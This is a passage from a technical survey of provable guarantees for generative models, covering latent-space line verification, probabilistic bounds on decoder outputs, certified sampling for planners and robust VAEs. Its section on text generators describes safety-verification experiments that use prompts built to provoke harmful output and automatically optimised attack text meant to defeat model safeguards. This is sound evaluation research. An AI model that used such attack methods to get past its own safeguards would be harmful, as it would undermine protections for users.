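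Two further tests required that certainty. In the first, the line ran from the code of a photograph to the code of its mirror image, so the head appeared to turn. None of the 40 attributes describes the direction of the head, so no verdict should change. ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 attributes were correct along the whole line, a figure the paper describes as the worst case. The probability bounds were less than 0.000003 apart, and each took less than 50 seconds. Every attribute that the method failed to prove did change somewhere on the line, so the relaxation caused none of the failures in this test.

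The second test added a moustache to a face. Mirman and colleagues used 80,000 training images to compute a latent vector m for the attribute "mustache", then followed the line from the face's code o to o + 2m. They proved that 30 of the 40 attributes did not change along this line. "NoBeard" was not one of the 30, and the bounds put the probability that it is unchanged at a random point on the line between 0.83522 and 0.83528. If its classification changes only once, the change comes about 84% of the way along.

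This may not be an error. Men with moustaches often have beards too, so the vector m may well add some beard, and the detector's changed output may be correct.

Both tests used a single photograph. They show that the method can answer such questions about a decoder of this size, but they provide little evidence of how often decoders or detectors preserve attributes.

### When the judge is another network

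The detector makes it possible to state conditions about meaning, which pixel distances express poorly, but the proof then covers the decoder and the detector together. According to Mirman and colleagues, the proof is about the decoder if one trusts the detector, and about the detector if one trusts the decoder to produce faces that differ only in the intended way. If one trusts neither, it shows only that the two are consistent with each other.

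Consistency alone can be easy to achieve. A detector that never reports baldness has a perfect score for "bald" on every line, whatever the decoder produces. The definition also uses the detector's output at the first endpoint as the reference. If the decoder fails to reproduce a pair of glasses anywhere on the line, the detector may report "no glasses" throughout, and the attribute counts as fully consistent. The tests with turned heads and moustaches are stricter in this respect because they use the correct labels.

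The certificate for the turned head also doesn't show that the head turns. A decoder that produced the same frontal face at every point could pass the check for all 40 attributes. To rule this out, the specification would need another condition, such as a pose estimate that changes steadily from one end to the other.

Another problem is that the detector learned from real photographs, while the decoder's images are often blurry or distorted. The proof does not show that the detector is reliable on such images. A person would have to check this separately by looking at decoded images and comparing their own judgement with the detector's output.

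### How little of the latent space a line covers

A random latent vector has zero probability of lying on any particular line or finite collection of lines. A proof for a line therefore gives no guarantee about images decoded from random latent vectors, although it covers infinitely many images.

Lines can also pass through unusual parts of the latent space. If each of 64 latent coordinates follows a standard normal distribution, a typical latent vector has a length of about 8. The midpoint between two independent vectors has a length of about 5.7, and roughly one random vector in 3,500 is that short. The middle of an interpolation between unrelated images may therefore be poor evidence of how the decoder usually behaves. This matters less for an image and its mirror image, whose codes are probably closer together. One could also use short straight segments to approximate a curve along which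 the vectors keep their typical length.

A proof along a line also covers latent vectors very close to it. If the detector's score stays at least m away from zero along the line, and the decoder and detector together have a Lipschitz constant L, the verdict also holds at every latent vector within m/L of the line. But L is usually large for ordinarily trained networks, which makes this distance small, and even a fairly wide tube around the line would fill a negligible share of a 64-dimensional space.

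This objection rules out using a few lines to certify a whole generator. It matters much less when people care about the line itself, as with a photo editor whose slider adds a moustache, or a test of whether a classifier changes its answer as a head turns. In those cases, the more pressing question is whether the line represents the intended change.

### Latent directions that change one thing

The moustache vector may also have added a beard, and a line between two photographs changes everything that differs between them, including lighting and background. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this problem with GCERT, a framework that represents a change of meaning in an image as a direction in the latent space of a generative model. A segment in that direction defines the inputs on which a classifier's output should stay the same, and a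 line verifier such as ExactLine or GenProve can check whether it does.

GCERT requires the latent space to have two properties, independence and continuity. Independence means that moving in one direction changes only one aspect of the image. Continuity means that a small step in the latent space makes only a small change to the image's meaning. This is stronger than mathematical continuity, which every ReLU decoder has, because a mathematically continuous decoder can still change the image so abruptly that two nearby latent vectors give quite different images.

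To obtain these properties, GCERT adds a regularisation term when training the generator. The proof therefore applies to the retrained generator, which makes GCERT less useful for certifying an existing decoder. The decoder specification of Dathathri and colleagues tests the decoder itself, whereas GCERT uses the generator to define a test for a classifier.

A line verifier can be exact about the images the generator produces and still reach the wrong verdict about an intended change, such as eyeglasses or weather, if the generator represents that change poorly.

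### Planes and newer generators

Three latent vectors span a triangle, which could contain, for example, every combination of a partly turned head and a partly added moustache. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extends exact propagation to such two-dimensional regions. The tool stores each region as a list of a polygon's corners. If a ReLU's input is positive at some corners and negative at others, the tool finds the two points on the polygon's edges where the input is zero and cuts the polygon between them. It repeats this until no ReLU switches inside any piece. The network is then linear on each piece, so a convex condition holds everywhere on the triangle if it holds at every corner of every piece.

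The running time can be exponential in the worst case, though Sotoudeh and Thakur did not encounter this in their tests. They used the method to explain a network's decisions, draw its decision boundaries and repair its errors, but did not test it on decoders.

The number of pieces that exact propagation must track can grow steeply with each extra latent dimension. If 1,000 ReLUs in the first layer switch along a line, they cut it into at most 1,001 pieces. In a plane, 1,000 straight cuts can produce 500,501 pieces, and in an eight-dimensional latent space about 2.4 × 10¹⁹. A box method such as ApproxLine's could merge many of these pieces, but exact propagation will probably remain limited to very low dimensions.

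Other work uses larger latent regions and accepts some loss of precision. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes sets of driving scenes as convex polytopes, regions with flat sides, in the latent space of a VAE. The decoded images usually do not form a convex set, so the double-exposure problem can return if a verifier encloses them all at once. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (Hanspal, 2023) uses an invertible encoder to define the set of images, partly because verification through an ordinary decoder scales poorly and depends on how well the decoder reconstructs images.

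A more basic obstacle with newer generators is that ExactLine and SyReNN need every layer to be piecewise linear, and attention and layer normalisation are not. Either can bend a straight segment into a curve that no finite number of straight pieces matches exactly. A diffusion model also applies its network many times, and the cuts from each pass would accumulate. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues) brings verification to planners built from GANs and diffusion models, but its purpose is to steer generation towards plans that meet a requirement. As of late 2026, no published proof appears to cover every output along a latent line for a large diffusion model that generates images.

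## Guarantees about randomly sampled outputs

Most uses of a generative model begin with a random latent vector. Proofs about single lines or small boxes in latent space almost never cover such a vector. For random outputs, the natural guarantee is an upper bound on the probability that an output violates the specification. One can prove this bound by analysing the network or infer it from samples.

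### Allowing a small probability of failure

A worst-case proof over every possible latent vector is rarely worth attempting. A normally distributed coordinate can take any real value, and *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues, 2018) points out that extreme values, however unlikely, can make a decoder produce garbage. In a ReLU decoder without a final sigmoid, some pixel usually grows without limit as the latent vector's norm increases, so no fixed bound on that pixel holds. A final sigmoid keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 in any decoder, so proving that bound gives no information about a particular one.

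Dvijotham and colleagues therefore accept a small probability of failure. Their decoder f takes a latent vector z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a conditioning input x, which the user supplies. The specification is

P(cᵀf(x, z) + d ≥ 0) ≤ ε for every x in 𝒳.

The vector c and the number d define a linear condition on the output, and ε is the allowed probability of violating it. Only z is random, and the probability bound must hold for every x in the box 𝒳.

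This form covers several useful properties. If the output must stay below a limit a, the expression is f(x, z) − a. If the output must rise with x, two inputs x₁ ≤ x₂ form one longer input, and the expression is f(x₁, z) − f(x₂, z). Convexity works the same way with three inputs, the third being the midpoint of the other two.

Even for a single x, the probability has no practical formula, because it depends on the shape of the region of latent vectors that cause a violation. The method replaces that region with a simpler one that contains it.

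### From a linear bound to a probability

The proof starts with a box of latent vectors, α ≤ z ≤ β. Bound propagation gives limits on every hidden value for all x in 𝒳 and all z in this box. A Lagrangian then combines the network's constraints, using multipliers λ, into an upper bound on the violation. The latent vector enters the network only through its first linear layer, so it enters the Lagrangian only through a linear term:

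cᵀf(x, z) + d ≤ G(λ, z) = g(λ) + ν·z.

The number g(λ) and the vector ν depend on the multipliers. To compute g(λ), the verifier maximises over each hidden value separately within its limits, which is easy for common activation functions. Linear bound propagation also produces a bound of this form.

If z is standard normal, ν·z is normal with mean zero and standard deviation ‖ν‖. The probability that G is at least zero is therefore the probability that a standard normal number exceeds −g(λ)/‖ν‖. The bound G is valid only inside the box, so the proof counts every latent vector outside it as a violation. This gives

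P(violation) ≤ ½ erfc(−g(λ) / (√2 ‖ν‖)) + P(z is outside the box),

where erfc is the complementary error function, a standard way of writing the tail of a normal distribution.

Suppose the latent vector has 16 coordinates, the box runs from −4 to 4 in each, and g(λ) = −3‖ν‖. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations with probability 0.00135. Each coordinate falls outside its interval with probability 0.000063, so at least one of the 16 does so with probability 0.0010. Adding the two gives a violation probability of at most 0.0024, or about one in 420 random draws.

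A worst-case proof over the same box would need a much larger margin. If all entries of ν are equal, ν·z reaches 16‖ν‖ at a corner of the box, so g(λ) would have to be −16‖ν‖ or lower instead of −3‖ν‖.

The inequality holds for any multipliers and any box, so Dvijotham and colleagues use gradient descent to look for the combination that gives the lowest total. A wider box contains more of the distribution but loosens the limits on the hidden values. With a box of ±3 in each of 16 coordinates, the probability of leaving the box is 0.042, so no choice of multipliers can bring the total below that.

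The toy decoder shows how much the choice of box can affect the bound. Let z be standard normal and require y₁ + y₂ < 6. Since y₁ + y₂ = |z| + z = 2ReLU(z), a violation occurs when z is at least 3, which has probability 0.00135. On the box from −4 to 4, the best linear upper bound on the sum is z + 4, which reaches 6 at z = 2. The method therefore bounds the violation probability by 0.023, including the probability that z falls outside the box. If the box instead runs from −4 to just below 3, the sum stays below 6 everywhere in the box. The bound is then just the probability that z falls outside the box, 0.0014, which is almost exact.

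The proof also establishes slightly more than the specification requires. For a given z, the same G bounds the violation at every x in 𝒳, so a single random draw of z satisfies the condition for all these inputs at once, not just for each one separately, with probability at least 1 − ε.

### The neural process experiment

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method on a neural process, a model that learns from many related functions. Given a few known points of a new function, it produces a distribution over functions that might fit them, and each latent vector determines one such function. The training functions were cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability that a random quantity is at most x and always rise from 0 to 1. The decoder had three hidden layers of 64 ReLUs.

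The experiment divided the input range into intervals of width 0.02 and set ε to 0.01. For each interval, the verifier looked for the smallest a such that the prediction is at most a with probability at least 99%, and for the largest corresponding lower limit b. Both limits rose with the input, as they should for this kind of function.

Rising limits don't prove that the sampled functions are increasing, because an individual function can dip and still stay between them. The paper shows how to write that property as a specification but reports no bound for it. It also doesn't compare the proved limits with the true 99% limits, which sampling could have estimated closely on a network this small.

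The method requires a condition that is linear in the output, so it does not directly apply to an image decoder's squared reconstruction error. A verifier could first bound that error from above by a linear function of the latent vector and then apply the same tail formula.

### Sampling only from verified regions

A model with a low failure probability can still produce unacceptable outputs. Giacomarra and colleagues prevent this with a method they call certified guidance, which changes the latent distribution but not the network. They look for latent boxes on which a verifier can prove that every output is acceptable, then draw latent vectors only from those boxes.

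Their models generate trajectories for vehicles and drones, and they write the requirements in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions on signals over time. A formula can require that a vehicle always stays at least two metres from a wall and eventually reaches a goal. A trajectory's robustness is a numerical score that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For the wall condition, the score is the smallest distance to the wall over the trajectory, minus two metres.

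The search works as follows:

1. Draw a random latent vector and use gradient ascent to move it to a point z* where the robustness is high.
2. Put a small box around z*, initially extending 0.01 in each direction, and use linear bound propagation to check that every trajectory from this box satisfies the formula.
3. Enlarge the box by 0.005 in each direction and check again, for as long as the proof succeeds and the box does not overlap an earlier one.
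4. Repeat from a new starting point, up to 20 times for a GAN and 5 times for a diffusion model.

Read literally, the published pseudocode tests each box again after its growth has failed, so it would reject every box. The implementation presumably keeps the last size that passed.

Let B₁, …, B_M be the resulting boxes and B their union. The probability of a box under the original distribution is a product over its coordinates,

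p(Bᵢ) = Πⱼ [Φ(uⱼ) − Φ(lⱼ)],

where lⱼ and uⱼ are the limits of coordinate j and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. To generate a trajectory, the new sampler picks box i with probability p(Bᵢ)/p(B), then draws each coordinate from a normal distribution truncated to the box's limits. Every output satisfies the formula, and any two latent vectors inside the boxes keep the same relative probability as before.

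Giacomarra and colleagues tested this on four planning tasks: crossing a U-shaped maze without touching the walls, turning left at a road junction, reaching a goal among obstacles, and flying a drone between buildings. They gave each GAN one latent coordinate per trajectory step, for a total of 15 to 30. A diffusion model's latent vector must be the same size as its output, so the diffusion models had around 30 coordinates on the two-dimensional tasks. The drone task would have needed about 90 coordinates and more diffusion steps, and they could not verify a diffusion model for it.

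The table gives the share of generated trajectories that satisfied the formula. "Guided" means ordinary gradient guidance, which searches for a high-scoring latent vector each time without proving anything about it.

| Task | GAN, original | GAN, guided | Diffusion, original | Diffusion, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 8% | 100% | 26% | 87% |
| Left turn | 27% | 72% | 36% | 100% |
| Obstacles | 11% | 96% | 9% | 56% |
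| Drone | 47% | 99% | – | – |

With certified guidance, the share was 100% in all seven cases. The original models' shares were low partly because of what the formulas require, since the junction model had also learned to go straight and turn right. But in the maze and obstacle tasks, the models introduced collisions that were absent from the training trajectories.

The diffusion results required several simplifications. The models used only six denoising steps, and their sampler was deterministic, so the initial noise fully determined the output. Their trajectories were also shorter than the GANs' on the maze and junction tasks. Even so, one verification check took about two hours, compared with two minutes for a GAN. Published diffusion models usually take many more steps, and long sampling chains are hard to bound.

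### How much of the distribution survives

The paper gives a formula for p(B), which determines how much of the original model remains, but no values for it. A rough calculation suggests that p(B) was very small. In 15 dimensions, a box extending 0.5 from its centre in each direction has a probability of at most 0.383¹⁵, or about one in 1.8 million. Twenty such boxes hold at most one in 90,000 of the original latent vectors, whereas 11% of the GAN's trajectories in the obstacle task were acceptable. Growing a box to that size in steps of 0.005 would take 98 enlargements, or more than three hours for a GAN and about eight days for a diffusion model, so the actual boxes may have been smaller.

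If the boxes hold little of the distribution, the planner loses variety. It might be able to generate five routes around an obstacle but keep only the two where the search happened to find a box. The trajectories within one small box are also likely to be nearly identical. The guarantee that relative probabilities stay the same applies only inside the boxes, so it does not prevent this loss of variety.

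Giacomarra and colleagues compare log-likelihoods under the original latent distribution and conclude that certified samples are at least as likely as guided ones. Their figures support this for the GANs, but on all three diffusion tasks the certified samples are less likely. Likelihood also doesn't measure variety, so a sampler that always drew from one tiny box in a typical part of the latent space would do well on this test.

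Rejection sampling is a simple alternative that generates a trajectory, checks it against the formula, and tries again if it fails. Checking takes little compute because it involves only one finished trajectory. Every accepted output satisfies the formula, and the accepted outputs follow exactly the original distribution restricted to acceptable trajectories, so no variety among them is lost. In the published timings, obtaining 200 acceptable trajectories this way took 3 seconds for the GANs and 15 seconds for the diffusion models. Certified guidance took half a second and 2 seconds, but only after hours of preparation, and a different starting state needs a new set of boxes. The main advantage of certified guidance is that the first attempt always succeeds, which matters when a planner has a strict deadline or when the original model almost never produces an acceptable plan.

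Other planners enforce safety while they generate a trajectory. *Latent Barrier Steering* (2026) describes several that use control barrier functions. Such a function is positive in safe states, and limiting how fast it can fall keeps the system in them. SafeDiffuser builds this limit into the denoising process, while SafeFlowMatcher applies it only in a final correction of the path. *ASAP* (2026) extends the approach to newer planners that generate a trajectory in one or a few steps.

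Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) object in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* that these methods often assume simplified physics, and that planners with millions of neurons are too large to verify directly. They sample plans from the planner and verify, for each one, that a controller with at most 100 neurons can follow it safely from a range of starting states despite disturbances. At run time, the robot uses a library of verified plans. As with latent boxes, the guarantee covers only the stored plans, but these come from the full-sized planner.

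### What a confidence level means

Sampling can limit the failure probability without any analysis of the network. If the true probability of a violation is p, then n independent samples contain no violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

with 95% confidence. This is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which also handles samples that contain violations. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the two-sided version, which puts 0.025 in place of 0.05.

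By this formula, about 1,250 samples without a violation give the limit of 0.0024 from the worked example above. A decoder can produce them in seconds, and the number needed does not depend on its size or architecture. A limit of one in a million requires about three million samples without a violation.

The 95% confidence level applies to the procedure rather than to any particular limit. If many people each drew their own samples and computed a limit, at least 95% of them would get one above p. The rest would get a wrong limit with no visible sign of the error. The bound of Dvijotham and colleagues has no such uncertainty, because its only randomness is the draw of the latent vector. It also holds for every x in a set, whereas the sampling limit applies to one x, or to inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution.

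Conformal calibration uses samples to choose a threshold instead of estimating a probability. Suppose we encode 999 random digits, decode one random latent vector from each resulting distribution, and sort the reconstruction errors. The error for another random digit, processed the same way, exceeds the 990th smallest with probability at most 1%. This requires only that the 1,000 cases are exchangeable, meaning that all their orderings are equally likely.

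The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a threshold with a higher failure rate. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance of an unlucky set separately from the failure rate. Its diffusion model learns which states a physical system can reach, and the model's denoising error serves as a score for how unusual a state is. A statistical test on held-out trajectories then picks a threshold for each time step. With probability at least 80% over the held-out data, the resulting sets miss at most 0.1% of the states at every time step. The method worked on a chemical simulation with 8,192 state variables, far more than set-based verifiers can handle. But the procedure may fail one time in five, a risk few people would accept in a safety case.

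Both guarantees also require future cases to come from the same distribution as the samples. Nath and colleagues note that data from a system under feedback control often fails to meet this requirement because the system's behaviour changes over time.

### Why samples miss a chosen worst case

Suppose a decoder fails in a region of latent space that random draws hit once in a million times. A test with 1,250 samples will miss this region 99.9% of the time and correctly report a low failure rate. But an attacker who can choose the latent vector can make the decoder fail every time. The bound on the failure probability still holds, but it does not protect against such an attacker.

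The two kinds of guarantee may barely overlap. If the MNIST decoder has 16 latent coordinates, a million random draws from the encoder's distribution would probably all fall outside the box at α = 0.5, which the semidefinite proof covers completely.

A small failure probability also does not limit how bad the failures are. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, make this point about the states a physical system can reach. A region with very little probability can extend far beyond the estimated set, and a rarely reached state can still be unsafe. They prove that finding every reachable state to within a distance r can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n. For a system that neither expands nor contracts, the lower limit is (R/2r)ⁿ, ignoring logarithmic and other factors, where R is the radius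 of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. With R/r = 20 and n = 16, that is 10¹⁶ samples.

This limit applies to methods that use only the sampled end states. A verifier with access to a decoder's weights has more information, so it can cover a continuous region without testing every point in it.

### Text generators

In work on language models, "decoder" instead means a network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The sampler uses these probabilities to pick one at random, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because a new random choice occurs at every step, there is no latent vector to put a box around.

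The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In principle, one could compute the exact probability of an acceptable response by listing every possible response, checking each one and adding up the probabilities of those that pass. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶⁰ sequences of 32 tokens, which is too many to list.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) get useful bounds from a small part of this list. Their verifier builds a tree whose branches are partial responses, and it applies a fixed test, which they call an oracle, to each complete response it reaches. Suppose the responses that passed have a total probability of 0.55 and those that failed have 0.15. The remaining 0.30 belongs to branches the verifier has not finished, so the probability of an acceptable response must lie between 0.55 and 0.85, whatever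 those branches contain.

The verifier always extends the unfinished branch with the highest probability. A branch is never more probable than the one it grew from, so the verifier reaches every branch above a chosen probability tolerance before any branch below it. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order can resolve all branches above the tolerance with fewer runs of the network. If the tolerance is 0.001, fewer than 1,000 partial responses of any one length can be above it, so responses of up to 32 tokens need at most 32,000 runs.

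This approach needs no relaxation because it runs the network on particular inputs rather than analyzing a continuous set of them. The size of the network affects only how much compute each run takes, and the method handled models with up to 70 billion parameters, far more than any model in the literature on image decoders.

The experiments used 300 prompts for each of three tasks, and each prompt combined an ordinary request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of an acceptable response is provably below 90%, and as safe if it is provably at least 90%. The table shows two of the tasks: completing code, where the test checks for known insecure patterns, and continuing provocative text, where the Detoxify classifier checks for toxic language.

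| Model | Code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. On toxicity, the verifier certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that draws random responses and adds up their probabilities. Random sampling wastes effort because it often repeats likely responses, which adds nothing to the bounds.

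The third task tested whether a model reveals email addresses from a leaked collection. Wadhwa and colleagues combined their proofs with a Clopper-Pearson interval over the prompts. For each of the five models, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution are risky. The uncertainty comes only from sampling 300 prompts, because they proved the verdict on each one.

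The main restriction is response length, which the experiments capped at 16 or 32 tokens. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely response of 32 tokens has a probability of 0.034, but one of 200 tokens has a probability of less than one in a billion. For long responses, a verifier therefore finds almost no complete responses of noticeable probability and cannot prove that a prompt is safe. It can still prove that a prompt is risky if the violation appears early and no later text can undo it. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, and its published guarantees cover only sampling directly from them, not from the adjusted probabilities that many applications use.

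As with the attribute detector for faces, the proof covers the generator and the test together, so a response that readers would find offensive still counts as acceptable if Detoxify doesn't flag it.

Nazeri and colleagues build a similar tree but compute only a lower limit on the probability of a harmful response. To find harmful branches quickly, they first explore those where the network's internal activations resemble its activations on known harmful examples more than those on harmless ones. If this guides the search poorly, the limit is smaller but still valid. For one prompt about robbing a bank, the limit was 1.3 in a million, while a Clopper-Pearson interval with the same budget of 1,000 tokens ran from zero to 0.10. The true probability could be anywhere between 1.3 in a million and 0.10. The method can prove that harmful responses are possible and provide examples, but it cannot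 show that a model is safe. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of it on their prompts, it certified fewer as risky than BEAVER did.

For long responses, the available guarantees are statistical. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) defines a response's risk as the probability that it is unsafe, as estimated by a separate network called a guardrail model. The method uses the average risk on a calibration set of N prompts to compute an upper limit on risk that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If every calibration response has zero risk, one of the paper's two formulas for this limit reduces to 1 − δ^(1/N), which is also the Clopper-Pearson limit for a sample with no unsafe responses.

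Their theorem, as printed, bounds the risk of a single response, but the formula can only bound the average risk across responses. Suppose 5% of responses have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0. With enough calibration data, the bound will be close to 0.05, but one response in twenty will have a risk far above it.

Kang and colleagues also use a sampler that checks the text so far with the guardrail after each complete claim and regenerates the claim if the risk is too high. They prove that, if an unsafe claim always makes the whole response unsafe, the basic version of this procedure samples from the model's original distribution restricted to responses that the guardrail accepts. It is a form of rejection sampling that discards one claim at a time instead of a whole response. The procedure took about 7 seconds per response, compared with more than 40 for generating ten responses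 and keeping the safest, and its responses had a lower average risk.

The calibration prompts were harmful requests from two public collections, with added text that an automated attack had optimised to defeat the model's safeguards. The limit therefore applies to new prompts of that kind. It no longer applies if an attacker develops a different technique, because that changes the distribution of prompts.

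## Generative models trained or modified to have provable stability

Most of the methods described so far start from a trained network, so the bound they can prove depends on how it was trained. The alternative is to choose a bound first, then train or modify the model to guarantee it. For a VAE, this requires a definition of stability that covers the whole system, including the random sampling between the encoder and the decoder.

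### Robustness when the output is random

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, propose such a definition. Let f(x) be the reconstruction of an image x, and let δ be a change to the image. The VAE is r-robust to δ at x if

P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r) > P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ > r).

In words, the reconstruction is more likely than not to move by at most r.

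Unlike a classifier's answer, a reconstruction changes slightly with almost any change to the image, so the definition needs a distance r. It also needs a probability, because the encoder samples randomly. Even two reconstructions of the same image differ, and a limit that had to hold for every draw would usually fail.

For a VAE that already exists, Camuto and colleagues estimate how large δ can be before r-robustness fails. Let p be the probability that a reconstruction of the unaltered image lies within r of the one decoded from the encoder's mean. The margin is then at least about

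σ_min Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖,

where σ_min is the encoder's smallest standard deviation, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and ‖J‖ measures how steeply the encoder's mean changes with the image. With σ_min = 0.1, p = 0.977 and ‖J‖ = 1, the margin is 0.2. The formula works because the encoder's own noise masks a small shift. If an event has probability p under a normal distribution, moving the distribution by k standard deviations leaves the event with a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − k).

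This certificate is only approximate because it treats the encoder's mean as linear near x and assumes that δ leaves the standard deviations unchanged. For a ReLU encoder, the linear treatment is exact only until a ReLU switches. The certificate also applies to a VAE that has already been trained and gives no way to set the margin in advance.

### Choosing the Lipschitz constants first

Barrett and colleagues fix the margin in advance by limiting the Lipschitz constants of both networks. Suppose the decoder has constant a, the encoder's mean has constant b, and the encoder's standard deviations are a fixed vector σ. The proof has three steps:

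1. Draw one latent vector for x and another for x + δ. The means of the two distributions are at most b‖δ‖ apart, so the expected squared distance between the draws is at most b²‖δ‖² + 2‖σ‖². Barrett and colleagues use the slightly looser 4‖σ‖².
2. Two reconstructions can be more than r apart only if their latent vectors are more than r/a apart.
3. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t.

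Together these give

P(reconstructions more than r apart) ≤ a²(b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖²) / r².

To keep the reconstruction within r with probability ε, it is enough that

‖δ‖ < √((1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b.

This margin does not depend on the image, so it holds for every input, including unseen images. A second bound, based on the tail of the chi-squared distribution, is better when ε is high or σ is small. The certified margin is the larger of the two bounds.

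If the standard deviations vary with the image, the proof also requires a Lipschitz constant c for them. The term 2‖σ‖ becomes c‖δ‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖, and the margin has to be computed separately for each image. The published formula for this margin omits a square on ‖σ(x)‖ that appears in its proof.

Barrett and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The VAEs had ten latent coordinates, three fully connected layers in each network, and Lipschitz constants between 5 and 12. The experiments used r = 8 and ε = 0.5. The table gives the two global bounds for these settings with ‖σ‖ = 0.1, and also for a stricter probability of 95%.

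| Constant of each network | Certified margin, ε = 0.5 | Certified margin, ε = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.05 | none |
| 12 | 0.04 | none |

Within a margin of 0.22, an attacker can change one pixel by 0.22, or all 784 pixels by 0.008 each. The limit on the output, a distance of 8, is loose by comparison. It exceeds even the 6.4 that the latent-box specification allows, so a reconstruction could turn into another digit without violating the guarantee.

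Part of the weakness comes from the definition, which compares two independent draws, so the encoder's ordinary noise counts as instability. If both reconstructions used the same random draw, they could never differ by more than ab‖δ‖. With both constants at 5, the margin would be 0.32, and the guarantee would hold with certainty instead of with probability one half.

The margins estimated by attacking the trained models were never below the certified margin and were often much larger. The Lipschitz VAEs also withstood attacks better on average than a standard VAE. But their reconstructions got worse as the margin rose, as measured by the likelihood of the test images. Barrett and colleagues found Lipschitz constants of about 5 to 10 most useful, because lower constants degrade reconstruction too much and higher ones leave the model about as robust as an ordinary VAE.

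Bounding a decoder's Lipschitz constant also makes a latent-box specification easy to prove. If the constant is 5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, a box that extends three standard deviations either way from its centre in each dimension has corners 0.3 from the centre, so the output anywhere in the box differs from the output at the centre by at most 1.5.

### Why the layers have to be trained this way

Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid but often very loose bound for an ordinary decoder. Suppose a decoder has two latent coordinates and three layers. The first layer multiplies the coordinates by 4 and ½, the second by ½ and 4, and the third by 4 and ½. If the inputs are non-negative, the ReLUs between the layers have no effect.

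Each of the three layers can stretch a change by a factor of up to 4, so the product of their constants is 4³ = 64. But the decoder multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 1, so its true Lipschitz constant is 8. If the output must stay within a distance of 8, using the product limits latent changes to 0.125, even though changes of up to 1 are safe.

Now suppose training forces every layer to stretch all directions equally, by a factor of 2. The decoder can still expand changes as much as before, but the product of the layers' factors, 2³ = 8, now equals the true constant.

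Barrett and colleagues approximate this in practice. During training, an iterative procedure called Björck orthonormalisation replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one that stretches no direction. Multiplying each layer's output by the cube root of M then gives a three-layer network a Lipschitz constant of at most M. A network with ReLUs would not use the full limit, because setting negative values to zero shrinks changes. The networks therefore use GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups and preserves the size of small changes.

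The published calculation is still looser than necessary because it treats the decoder's final sigmoid as having a Lipschitz constant of 1, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼. A decoder with a nominal constant of 5 therefore has a true constant of at most 1.25. With that value, the same theorem gives a 50% margin of about 1.1 instead of 0.22, so the certificates may be considerably stronger than Barrett and colleagues realised.

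The lower constant may also help explain a side effect they observed, in which the encoder spreads its latent vectors far beyond the prior. To reproduce two digits that are 6.4 apart, a decoder with a constant of 1.25 needs latent vectors at least 5.1 apart. Two random draws from a ten-dimensional standard normal prior are typically about 4.5 apart. If the latent vectors spread out, a draw from the prior may land where the decoder had little training, and the generated image may be worse. Giving more weight to the penalty that pulls the encoder towards the prior reduced the spread.

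### Training against a computed bound

Xu and colleagues train for robustness without limiting any Lipschitz constant. For each training image, they use interval propagation to pass a box of slightly altered images through the encoder, which gives a range for each latent mean and standard deviation. They then build a latent box that is a support set for every distribution in those ranges.

A second interval pass bounds the decoder's error over this box. Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent can lower the bound by adjusting both networks. Interval bounds are loose on ordinarily trained decoders, but they are useful here because training penalises the weights that loosen them.

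A Lipschitz VAE's margin limits only how far the reconstruction moves, while the bound of Xu and colleagues limits the error itself. However, their bound has to be computed for each image, whereas the margin is the same for all images.

### Smoothing a generator's outputs

Retraining a large generator is often impractical. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead wraps an existing network in a sampling procedure and certifies the wrapped network. The procedure runs the network on many copies of the input, each with normally distributed noise added, and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs.

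The centre of the smallest ball is much less sensitive to a few extreme outputs than the average is, and averaging would also blur images. Finding the centre exactly can be hard, so the basic version picks the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. The result is therefore always an image that the generator produced.

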